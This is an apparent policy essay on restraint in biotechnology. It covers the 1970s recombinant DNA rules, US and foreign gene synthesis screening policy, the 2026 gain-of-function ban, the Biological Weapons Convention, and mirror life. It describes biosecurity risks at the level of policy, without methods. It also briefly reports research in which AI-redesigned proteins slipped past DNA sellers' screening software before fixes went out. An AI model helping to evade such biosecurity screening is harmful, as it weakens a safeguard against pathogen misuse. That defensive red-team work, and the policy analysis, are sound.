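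The order of events supports an explanation that combines new evidence and commercial pressure. NIH published its first proposals for revision in September 1977, after Falmouth but almost a year before Genentech made insulin, so new evidence probably explains the first relaxation better than commercial pressure does. The later relaxations followed a rush of investment and a Supreme Court ruling in June 1980 that allowed patents on engineered organisms. Walters notes that the industrialised countries relaxed their rules roughly in parallel. Their reading of the same research could explain this, but so could a reluctance to be the last with strict rules.

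### The British alternative

Britain gave its rules a firmer legal basis than the United States did. A working party reported to Parliament in January 1975, a month before Asilomar, and in 1976 the government created the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group. Its members included trade unionists and representatives of the public as well as scientists and industry. From August 1978, regulations under workplace safety law required anyone planning genetic manipulation experiments to notify the authorities, whether they worked for a university or a company. The United States never passed an equivalent law, so Genentech and Eli Lilly submitted their plans for large-scale production to the NIH committee voluntarily.

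But Britain relaxed its controls at about the same time. In 1979 the advisory group began using a scheme devised by the biologist Sydney Brenner to assess how likely a foreign gene was to get into a person, work there and do damage. As a result, many experiments moved to lower levels of containment. The law gave workers a say and covered industry, so British companies could not opt out, but in this case it did not keep the rules strict for longer.

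### How much the case can support

The pause was easier to maintain because few laboratories could do the work, and their leaders knew one another and could mostly meet in one chapel. Once the guidelines replaced the moratorium, NIH could also punish scientists who broke the rules. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried without authorisation to treat two patients, in Israel and Italy, with recombinant DNA. NIH restricted his existing grants and made it harder for him to win new ones for three years. The threat of such penalties deters a professor who depends on public money much more than a company with private investors, and by 1982 such companies were doing more of the work.

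Critics also object to how few people took part in the decisions. Berg chose the Asilomar guests, and almost all were molecular biologists. When a British specialist in epidemics asked one panel whether its members had experience with germs that could cause an epidemic, they sheepishly admitted that they had too little. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, argued in an open letter to the meeting that biologists could not regulate themselves wisely without the public. Participants received copies but never formally discussed it. By the time NIH held public meetings and added members from outside biology, the scientists had already framed the question as one of laboratory safety.

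That frame left out the ethics of altering human beings, which Cline's experiment made urgent five years later, and it left out weapons. In June 1982 the NIH committee considered forbidding the use of recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons but decided not to, reasoning that the 1972 treaty banning such weapons already covered it. The committee was right, but a clause in the guidelines would have added a penalty that NIH itself could impose.

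Walters estimates that Asilomar and the guidelines delayed the research by two or three years at most, and considers that delay reasonable given what anyone knew in 1975. The delay stayed short because the hazard turned out to be small. If the Falmouth specialists had found that K-12 could spread, NIH would have had to keep its strictest rules just as investors were starting to pay for results. Genentech, Biogen (which funded Gilbert's trip) and Lilly would then have had a lasting reason to look for exempt methods and more lenient countries, and NIH had no power to stop them.

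## Gene synthesis and pathogen research: biosecurity rules in a biotechnology race

The main American biosecurity rules today, like the NIH guidelines of 1976, apply mostly to people who take federal money, although far more people can now do the work. A researcher who wants a gene no longer has to extract it from an organism, because dozens of companies make DNA to order. The insulin race was between laboratories and companies, but the United States and China now treat biotechnology as a contest between countries.

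### The biotechnology commission and China's plans

In April 2025 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress created, published its final report, *Charting the Future of Biotechnology*. One section is titled "The United States Must Win the Biotechnology Race". CSIS's *Understanding the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Report* summarises the commission's warning that China has made biotechnology a strategic priority for 20 years and that the United States has about three years to act before it risks falling behind for good.

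The commission mainly asked the government to spend $15 billion over five years, partly to attract private investment, according to Fierce Biotech's *Congressional commission urges $15B, more action to maintain US biotech advantage*. It also wanted simpler routes to market for familiar products. National Law Review quotes its aim of ensuring that the United States could both outrun Beijing and slow it down.

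The commission consulted more than 1,800 people and organisations and saw classified material, so its warning deserves attention. But the three-year deadline is a judgment that outsiders can't check, and some of the commissioners came from the industry that would receive the money.

BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns* (2025) points out that the commission also finished its work before the Trump administration froze billions of dollars in biomedical research funding and pushed out a quarter of the staff of the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. Anyone worried about the American lead had more reason to worry about those cuts than about the biosecurity rules described below.

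In 2022 China's economic planning commission published the country's first five-year plan for the bioeconomy, meaning the industries that use living things or their parts. The plan covered medicine, farming, and fuels and materials made from plants, and it aimed to put China among the world leaders by 2035. The same plan made biosecurity one of its main areas of work. In October 2025 the Communist Party listed biomanufacturing, the use of cells to produce chemicals and materials, among the industries to develop in the next five-year plan.

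The United States has also begun to act on the commission's second aim, slowing China down. The BIOSECURE Act of December 2025 stops federal agencies from buying equipment or services from biotechnology companies that the government designates as a concern. It also stops agencies from funding work that relies on those companies, according to Mondaq's *BIOSECURE And The Shift To Secure Biotech Supply Chains*. The first list of designated companies is due by 18 December 2026. In October the Treasury proposed a rule that would ban some American investments in Chinese biotechnology, according to Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026).

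These measures resemble the chip controls, but in this case the United States also depends on China. American drug companies rely on Chinese contractors such as WuXi AppTec for research and manufacturing and, according to Legal 500, can't replace them quickly. Cutting off those contractors would slow American drug development as well as hurt Chinese companies. The BIOSECURE Act allows up to five years for existing contracts to wind down.

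### What screening asks of a seller

In gene synthesis screening, a DNA seller checks the sequence ordered and the customer's identity. The need for it became clear in 2002, when scientists in New York State announced that they had built a working poliovirus from DNA they had ordered.

In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack describes the screening of DNA orders from the point of view of a company that sells DNA. Software first compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, staff look into the customer, their institution and the intended use, and then decide whether to make the DNA. Many sellers follow a common protocol written by the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, but nobody outside the group enforces it.

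Screening costs money, delays some orders and sometimes means turning a customer away. Even a small cost could matter. Gammack gives no figures, but suppose two companies can each make a gene for $90, and screening adds an average of $4 per order. The company that screens loses money at any price below $94. A competitor that doesn't screen can charge $93, make a $3 profit and win the customers who care mainly about price. It can also promise faster delivery because it never stops to investigate an order.

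This is the prisoner's dilemma again, but the players are companies in one market, and a government can change the payoffs by requiring every seller to screen. Both companies then pay the extra $4, customers pay slightly more, and neither company loses orders to the other by screening.

That is why Gammack wants Congress to regulate his industry. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that large American synthesis companies have endorsed a law covering the whole US market. In June 2026, researchers, security experts and former White House officials called for compulsory screening in an open letter published in GEN, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*.

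The companies' support is partly self-interested. A company that already screens orders benefits when the law imposes the same expense on its rivals, and it would benefit even more from rules written around its own methods. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator, among the risks of the current push for legislation. But self-interest doesn't make the companies wrong about the problem, and here it gives them a reason to support greater safety.

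A law could also help American companies compete abroad. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that sellers unwilling to screen would lose access to the world's largest market for synthetic DNA. Hopkins also expects that American conditions on market access could spread screening to other countries without a treaty. Anu Bradford described the same mechanism for EU law. This mechanism would be weaker against a foreign seller with few American customers, which could still supply buyers everywhere else.

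### American rules from 2010 to 2026

The first federal guidance, in 2010, was voluntary, and the government revised it in 2023 for several reasons (Federal Register, 2023). Biologists could by then easily convert RNA into DNA and back, so screening only one made little sense. Benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in a customer's own laboratory, had also become common.

Biden's 2023 order on AI turned voluntary screening advice into a condition of federal funding. It led to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which told federal agencies to make the researchers they funded buy only from sellers that screen orders. Because the government pays for many of these purchases, it could influence sellers without regulating them directly.

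Whether this works on a particular seller depends on its customers. Suppose a company makes a profit of $1 million a year before screening, and screening would cost it $100,000. It should screen if federally funded researchers bring in more than $100,000 of that profit, and otherwise it does better to give them up. A company that sells only to private customers has no reason to screen.

The 2024 framework had little time to show results. Its duties for sellers began on 26 April 2025, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Nine days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety of biological research, which gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. They took 18 months to do so.

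Sellers couldn't easily tell which rules applied in the meantime. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) says the May 2025 order countermanded the earlier requirements. Yet Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, expected the framework's stricter second stage to begin on 13 October 2026. That stage would require sellers to recognise sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble anything on a government list. Officials had promised guidance on how to do this but had not issued it eleven days before the deadline. The delay caused the most difficulty for companies that were trying to comply, since sellers that ignored screening had nothing to plan for.

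The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, and it takes full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes four main changes:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the screening standards and test both the software and the sellers. Sellers previously vouched for themselves.
- Sellers must check customers' identities, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The screening services will also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI.
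- New benchtop synthesizers must refuse to make anything that approved screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and be shut out for up to five years, and the violation can count against the researcher's whole institution.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports the reactions of several American biosecurity experts. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary screening to verified screening real progress. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy applies only to newly sold synthesizers, not the many already in laboratories. The government encourages manufacturers to buy those back but doesn't require it. Endy also doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work it has to do in a short time.

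The largest gap, which the NIH guidelines also had, is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any seller. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes that sellers will find it easier to screen everyone, which seems likely for a company with many university customers. But a person planning an attack would presumably not have federal funding, and could look for a seller that doesn't want federally funded customers.

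Only Congress can close this gap for the whole country. Republican senator Tom Cotton introduced S. 3741 in January 2026, which would direct the Commerce Department to require every gene synthesis provider to screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). Cotton presents the bill as a way to ensure American leadership in biosecurity, so he evidently sees no conflict between leading and regulating here. A House bill with a similar purpose, H.R. 10197, went to committee on 31 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bills before its term ends in early January, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress. California has considered its own version, AB 1864, but Gammack warns that separate state rules would be easy to avoid.

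Almost nobody says that gene synthesis screening would give China the lead, an objection that critics do raise against the AI bills. Screening delays a small share of orders, and an American laboratory working on a vaccine loses days at most, whereas a long review of an AI model could take months. The main obstacle to a screening law is that Congress passes few laws of any kind.

### Britain, the European Union and China

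Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. It asks sellers of synthetic DNA to check orders and customers, and asks buyers to choose sellers that do so. The European Commission went further in December 2025, when it proposed a Biotech Act. Most of the proposal is meant to help European biotechnology grow, for example by speeding up clinical trials. It would also require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen orders and check that customers, private as well as public, have a legitimate need for what they order.

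China's Biosecurity Law has been in force since April 2021 and covers epidemics, laboratories, genetic data, bioterrorism and more. It sorts biotechnology research into three risk levels. Only organisations legally established in China may do high- or medium-risk research, and they must get approval for it or register it with the authorities. The state also keeps a control list of important equipment and biological agents. Institutions must register purchases of listed items, and individuals may not buy them.

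These duties apply regardless of who pays for the research, so the Chinese law, as written, covers private laboratories that the American funding rules don't. But the law itself doesn't explicitly require DNA sellers to screen their orders, and its effect depends on what officials put on the control list and how well they check compliance.

| Rule | Is it binding? | Whom or what it misses |
|---|---|---|
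| US guidance, 2010 and 2023 | No | Any seller that ignores it |
| US framework, 2024 | Only through federal research funding | Privately funded buyers, and sellers that serve only them |
| US policy, November 2026 | Only through federal research funding, but with testing and penalties | The same groups, and synthesizers already in use |
| S. 3741, introduced January 2026 | Not unless Congress passes it | Sellers with no American business |
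| UK guidance, October 2024 | No | Any seller or buyer that ignores it |
| EU Biotech Act, proposed December 2025 | Not until the EU adopts it | Sellers with no EU business |
| China's Biosecurity Law, 2021 | Yes | Screening of DNA orders, which it doesn't explicitly require |

No rule now in force requires every seller in a country to screen every customer. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the goals of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. By 2030, Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 percent of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers. It also wants 90 percent to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. Even if the world reached both targets, a determined buyer would still have some sellers to try. Screening makes an attack harder and gives the police a chance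 to notice it, but a single careless seller can greatly weaken that protection.

### From a funding pause to a ban

DNA screening deals with people who might misuse biology. American governments have argued for longer about scientists who deliberately make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. This work is called gain-of-function research, though the term also covers a lot of harmless work. Supporters say that learning how a virus could become more contagious helps scientists spot dangerous strains and design vaccines early. Critics reply that an accident could start the kind of epidemic the research is meant to prevent.

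The argument became public in 2011, after two research groups altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets. The government responded in 2012 with a policy for reviewing federally funded research on 15 dangerous agents and toxins. In summer 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. That October, the Obama administration paused federal funding for research that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious.

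The pause lasted more than three years, compared with seven months for the moratorium on recombinant DNA. Berg and his colleagues had asked for that moratorium, but many virologists opposed the pause. The government could stop only research it funded, so it asked private funders and their researchers to pause voluntarily. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, once officials had a process for reviewing the riskiest proposals one by one.

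The Biden administration wrote a broader policy in 2024 that was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, Trump issued Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work and called for stricter rules.

Those rules came in the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. NIH's director called it the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research, in NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy sorts federally funded research into categories:

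- Agencies may not fund research that has a substantial risk of making a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, if it could do serious harm to society. Examples are making a virus spread more easily or helping it resist vaccines.
- Research that might fall into that group can get money only after an independent panel has reviewed it, normally within 90 days, and confirmed that it does not.
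- Agencies may not fund life sciences research in countries of concern, or research abroad by institutions or people of concern. In other countries, they must first check that local oversight is good enough.

Universities that take federal money must also examine their privately funded research and report any that might be dangerous. Institutions that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to do the same, although ignoring the advice could affect their chances of getting grants later. According to the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would need a new law.

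The earlier rules relied mostly on lists of pathogens. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* notes that the new rules could apply to any biological agent. A list is easy to follow but omits dangers that nobody anticipated. A definition based on consequences can cover new dangers, but scientists may not know whether an ordinary experiment, such as one on which hosts a virus can infect, qualifies. This uncertainty matters because failing to recognise and report unexpected dangerous results can lead to a five-year loss of funding. The policy reduces the uncertainty somewhat by excluding outcomes that experts would consider possible but highly unlikely.

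The same administration dropped the duty to report AI safety tests because it might slow American companies. Its stricter approach to pathogens has several likely causes. One is that many officials and Republican voters believe the COVID-19 virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan that had received American research money. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether it did, but the belief made an accident abroad feel like a more concrete danger than loss of control over AI did in early 2025.

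The industry had little to lose from the ban either, because it falls mainly on university virologists. The products that companies sell, such as medicines and engineered crops, rarely require anyone to make a pathogen more dangerous. The policy also allows the development of medical countermeasures, and officials can ask for a faster review of research critical to national security. Its ban on funding work in countries of concern fits the rivalry with China.

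In the policy, the administration says that some research should not happen "domestically or abroad in any circumstance", a claim it has never made about AI. It encourages other countries to stop too, but doesn't wait for them. By the logic of the first section's game, if making a virus more contagious adds more danger than advantage, a state does better to stop even when its rival continues. The administration appears to have reached that conclusion about these experiments. Virologists who think the research leads to better vaccines would put the advantage higher.

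### What AI has added so far

AI could increase the danger by helping people with little training do laboratory work, or by helping experts design things that don't exist in nature. The evidence on the first risk comes mainly from one randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong and colleagues (2026). They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks like those involved in building a virus. One group could use the internet and the leading AI chatbots of mid-2025, while the other had only the internet.

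The trial's main measure was how many people completed the core sequence of tasks. Four people in the group with AI did (about 5.2 percent), compared with five in the group without it (6.6 percent). The difference is far too small to be evidence that AI hurt performance, and the trial found no significant benefit either.

So few people finished that the trial could have missed a large effect. Even a result of ten finishers in the AI group and five in the other could easily have been due to chance. The results for individual tasks slightly favour AI. In growing cells, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the other, a difference just short of statistical significance. When the researchers combined the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. A modest benefit therefore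 fits the data better than a dramatic one, and no benefit remains possible.

A common explanation for the null result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skills people learn by practice and can't easily get from text. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the research institute RAND looked for other explanations in the participants' conversations with the chatbots. They found that the chatbots often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. This makes the trial less reassuring about the future, because better models can stop giving wrong answers even though they won't give a beginner manual skill. Developers have replaced the models in the trial several times since. The trial is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who already have the hands-on skill and might make better use of the advice.

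Researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used AI to design the genomes of 16 working viruses, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The viruses, described in *Science* in August 2026, infect only bacteria and could lead to new treatments. The same article describes how OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, which tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures and cut the cost of making a protein from $698 to $422 per gram. People still had to keep the laboratory running. Neither project shows that AI can design a virus that would cause a human epidemic, but both bring design and testing closer together.

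The July 2026 American policy doesn't prohibit purely computational research, even when it designs new biological agents, unless it involves a country or institution of concern. The policy applies once a researcher plans to make the agent. The White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor the computational work rather than restrict it, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). This spares the kind of research in which the United States most wants to lead. It also makes DNA screening more important, because a design on a computer can't infect anyone until somebody makes it.

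Screening has to keep up with AI. In October 2025 researchers reported in *Science* that some AI-redesigned proteins had got past sellers' screening software in computer tests. They hadn't shown that the proteins would be dangerous, and the companies had sent out fixes before the paper appeared. That was a good outcome, but it depended on well-meaning researchers finding the flaw first, and sellers will need more fixes as design tools improve. The November policy requires NIST to maintain the standards and keep testing the software, but only "subject to the availability of funding". A small, dependable budget for that work would probably do more for American biosecurity than another rewrite of the rules.

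## The Biological Weapons Convention and mirror life: two attempts at restraint in biology

National rules on DNA orders and pathogen research do not bind people in other countries, but two attempts at restraint in biology were meant to cover everyone. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 banned weapons that several states had already built, but gave nobody the power to inspect. Nobody has yet made mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image molecules, but scientists have campaigned against it since 2024.

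### A ban that depends on purpose

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, before any treaty required it. Germ weapons, whose effects depend on the weather, added little to a nuclear arsenal, and poorer states might benefit greatly from copying American work. The convention followed in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It now has 189 members, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026).

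Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire

- germs or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no protective or other peaceful justification;
- weapons, equipment or means of delivery designed to use them for hostile purposes or in armed conflict.

Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, but not to fill a bomb. Because the treaty has no list of forbidden germs, it also covers pathogens that nobody had imagined in 1972. But an inspector who found anthrax would still have to work out what it was for.

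The Biological Weapons Convention doesn't provide for inspectors. A British draft of 1969 would have let the United Nations investigate alleged attacks, but the Soviet Union opposed inspections. The United States accepted a treaty without them because it had already decided that biological weapons weren't worth having. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but the accused country may have a veto there.

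### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian drug and vaccine organisation, which did much of the secret research. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, estimated in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its peak. They worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

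In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak, but Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged Nixon to renounce biological weapons, found the Soviet account plausible in the 1980s. He changed his mind after leading a team to the city in 1992. The team mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility that year.

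The best evidence about the programme as a whole came from people who left it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described work that Western intelligence had badly underestimated. Britain and the United States privately pressed Moscow into allowing visits to four sites in 1991, where their experts saw signs of weapons work, which their hosts denied doing. A 1992 agreement allowed more visits, but these stopped in the mid-1990s, and Russia never opened its military laboratories.

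Alibek writes that he believed the Americans were running a secret programme too, until he toured American sites with a Soviet delegation in December 1991 and found none. He moved to the United States the following year. If his superiors shared his original belief, earlier inspections might have removed one reason for the Soviet programme, as they would in a trust game. But Alibek, as a defector, had reason to present himself as misled, and Soviet generals may have wanted the weapons whatever the Americans were doing.

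### Why the United States rejected inspections in 2001

From 1995, members negotiated a protocol to add checks to the treaty. The draft, which ran to about 200 pages by 2001, would have required governments to declare their biodefence programmes and certain other laboratories and factories. A new organisation would have visited some of these sites at random and investigated suspected violations.

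On 25 July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and said that revising it could not fix it. He argued that it would not catch cheats and would put commercial secrets and national security at risk. Inspections could both miss cheats and expose secrets, because a cheat can clean a fermenter before a visitor arrives, but a drug company can't easily hide the layout of a production line that took years to perfect. American companies led the world in biotechnology, so they had the most to lose from such visits.

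The concern about biodefence became clearer that September, when *The New York Times* reported on secret American projects. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, and the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from equipment anyone could buy. Officials said both projects were meant to help them understand threats. Critics replied that the treaty permits defensive research on germs but has no such exception for weapons. If another country had built the same bomblet, American officials would probably have treated it as evidence of cheating.

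Supporters of the protocol, including most American allies, thought random visits would make it riskier to hide weapons work inside a declared laboratory, though they did not expect the visits to find every violation. Iraq's experience partly supports both sides. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors had much stronger powers there than the protocol would have given them, but they still needed four years to get Iraq to admit that it had made biological weapons. They did so partly by showing that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use. Persistent inspectors can uncover a programme, but occasional visits to declared sites would have been a much weaker test.

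Competition therefore weakened verification more than the ban itself. The United States could give up the weapons without hurting its drug industry, but it was unwilling to let foreigners inspect that industry's factories.

### The talks in 2025 and 2026

Members did not return to serious talks on compliance until December 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The group's target was to finish by the end of 2025, but it did not. In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention using "an AI verification system that everyone can trust", but he did not explain how AI would determine what equipment such as a fermenter was being used for.

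The working group held its ninth session in August 2026. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes progress toward a body that would review scientific developments, including on how often it would report. Compliance and verification is one of the group's seven subjects. Members still disagreed sharply about trade. Some wanted easier access to biological materials and equipment for peaceful use, and others wanted to keep the right to refuse exports. The group had five negotiating days left to finish its report. It can only make recommendations to a 2027 review conference, which decides by consensus, so a single state can block an inspection system.

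Members accuse one another of violating the treaty but cannot settle the accusations. The lack of inspectors protects states that cheat and also makes it hard for an innocent state to clear its name. The US State Department has concluded in compliance reports that Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies. In 2022 Russia took a complaint about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine to the Security Council, which declined to investigate. In April 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy head of Russia's security council, accused the United States and NATO of violating the treaty through more than 300 laboratories worldwide. La Nouvelle Tribune notes that he gave no documented proof.

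### Why scientists warned against mirror life

Many biological molecules have a handedness, or chirality. Like a left and a right glove, such a molecule and its mirror image can't be superimposed. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, while the sugars in DNA are right-handed. Chemists can already make some molecules in the opposite form. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of these reversed molecules. It could come only from a laboratory, because evolution could not reverse every molecule at once.

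In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in *Science* that nobody should make a mirror bacterium (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). Several of them had once hoped to create such organisms. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), they were concerned that a mirror bacterium might escape both immune systems and the viruses and predators that keep bacteria in check, because all of these recognise bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules. It could then cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment. Most existing antibiotics would probably not work against it.

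Much of this is extrapolation, since nobody can test a mirror bacterium without making one. The bacterium would also start at a disadvantage, because many natural nutrients would have the wrong handedness for it. *Mirror Image Biology* (National Academies, 2026) describes a September 2025 workshop where American experts disagreed about how the immune system would respond and whether such an organism could survive outdoors. The workshop's sponsor, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, takes advice from 11 people who co-wrote the *Science* article, so the panel is unlikely to have been chosen to play down the danger.

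Even a modest chance that a mirror organism would cause an irreversible disaster is reason enough not to build one, because the benefits are so small. The main proposed use is to make mirror-image drugs, which last longer in the body because enzymes can't easily break them down. Chemists can make such molecules without a living organism, so the gain would be a slightly cheaper way to make a few medicines.

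### From a warning to funding rules

Governments had paid for some of the early work. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found two American grants from 2019, totaling nearly $4 million, to the University of California, San Diego, and Yale University. Their stated aim was to design, build and safely deploy mirror cells. The EU and China had also shown interest, but the Service could not verify how much either had spent.

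As of July 2026, no group was known to be trying to create a mirror organism, according to *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026). *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a RAND paper published the same month (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), notes that some laboratories have stated this as a goal. Both accounts could be true if those laboratories have dropped the goal or have worked only on early steps towards it.

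Official bodies have mostly supported the warning:

- Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety reviewed the scientists' analysis in 2025 and agreed with its main findings, as Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, report.
- In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high". In UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*, they recommended a global forum to set limits before anyone could build it.
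- UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and called for a precautionary worldwide moratorium, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.
- The U.S. Government included mirror organisms in its July 2026 ban on federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

Of these measures, only the American ban has direct legal force, and it mentions mirror organisms only in a footnote. The BWC would ban a mirror bacterium meant as a weapon, but no treaty forbids creating mirror life for a peaceful purpose such as basic research.

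Private funders could close part of this gap. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman want as many funders as possible to promise not to support work aimed at creating mirror bacteria, because a researcher refused by one funder can apply to another. They estimate that $500 million to $1 billion might shorten the time needed to create mirror bacteria, which experts expect to be ten years or more. That is at least 125 times the value of the two American grants, but a large company or a government could easily afford it.

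### Who objects, and to what

No government appears to have publicly opposed a ban on mirror organisms. The serious disagreement is about the steps towards making them, especially the mirror ribosome. A ribosome is the part of a cell that builds proteins, and a mirror version could produce mirror proteins much faster than chemists can. It might also bring scientists much closer to making a mirror cell. WHO reports that some scientists think nobody should build a mirror ribosome.

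A laboratory in Hangzhou, China, has been trying to build a simplified mirror ribosome since 2016, and its head opposes early restrictions on such research. He argues that the danger is remote because his group needed nearly four years to make one piece of mirror protein about 470 amino acids long, and a living cell needs hundreds or thousands of different components. He also expects the ribosome to speed up the search for drugs. He thinks a ban now would be like banning gene cloning long before anyone had used it to make insulin.

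He supports limits on dangerous organisms but wants governments to wait for a clear milestone before restricting the preparatory work. His proposed milestone is the first self-reproducing, natural-handed cell that scientists build from biological parts. He argues that a mirror cell would be much harder to build, so governments would still have time to act.

Kalra and colleagues reject this approach because they expect few reliable warning signs, and because the first successful experiment might be impossible to contain. Their objection is strongest if a mirror cell could soon follow an ordinary synthetic cell, but nobody knows whether it could. The milestone may also be fairly close. In 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell, SpudCell, that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. SpudCell isn't alive in the usual sense, but a government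 that planned to wait for the milestone should probably already be drafting its rules.

Scientists could sign the warning without supporting a ban on every earlier step. Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs both signed it, and later wrote *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes* (Evans, Callender and colleagues, 2025) with a philosopher, a sociologist and an ethicist. The paper calls for a more nuanced public discussion of the preparatory technologies. Participants in the National Academies workshop likewise wanted well-defined points at which scientists would stop and review the evidence before continuing.

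### Was mirror life easier because nobody stood to gain?

| | Biological weapons | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|
| Value of going first | Small for the United States by 1969, but apparently large for the Soviet Union | Small, since chemistry can supply the main benefit |
| Number of actors | A few states in 1972; more states and perhaps small groups now | Nobody yet; at first, probably only well-funded teams |
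| Visibility | Weapons work looks like vaccine work, and a huge programme stayed mostly hidden for over 15 years | Academic researchers publish their progress, but a secret programme might give little warning |
| Cost to useful research | Almost none from the ban; possible loss of commercial and defence secrets from inspections | Almost none from a ban on organisms; possible loss of drugs and knowledge from limits on earlier steps |

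The arguments over mirror biology fit the explanation that people accept restraint when they have little to gain. Scientists agree most about the mirror organism, which has hardly any use, and least about the mirror ribosome, which could help them make drugs. The scientists who gave up on creating mirror life lost a research goal and a few million dollars, which is little compared with giving up an industry or an army.

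Fear of shared harm could explain the same pattern. The organism is both less useful and much more dangerous than the ribosome, so we can't tell from this case which difference matters more. Shared harm also distinguishes mirror life from some of the Soviet weapons. Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, and a state can vaccinate its own soldiers against smallpox. No state could expect to protect its crops, livestock and forests from a mirror bacterium that spread as the scientists fear.

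Restraint can make sense for a state even if its rival races, when racing offers small gains and risks large shared losses. In the first section's game with shared harm, racing adds at least 0.5 to a state's own expected loss, so a state that gained only 0.1 by racing would do better to hold back whatever its rival did. Kalra and colleagues accordingly want the United States to commit to never developing mirror life, even if it suspects that another country is doing so.

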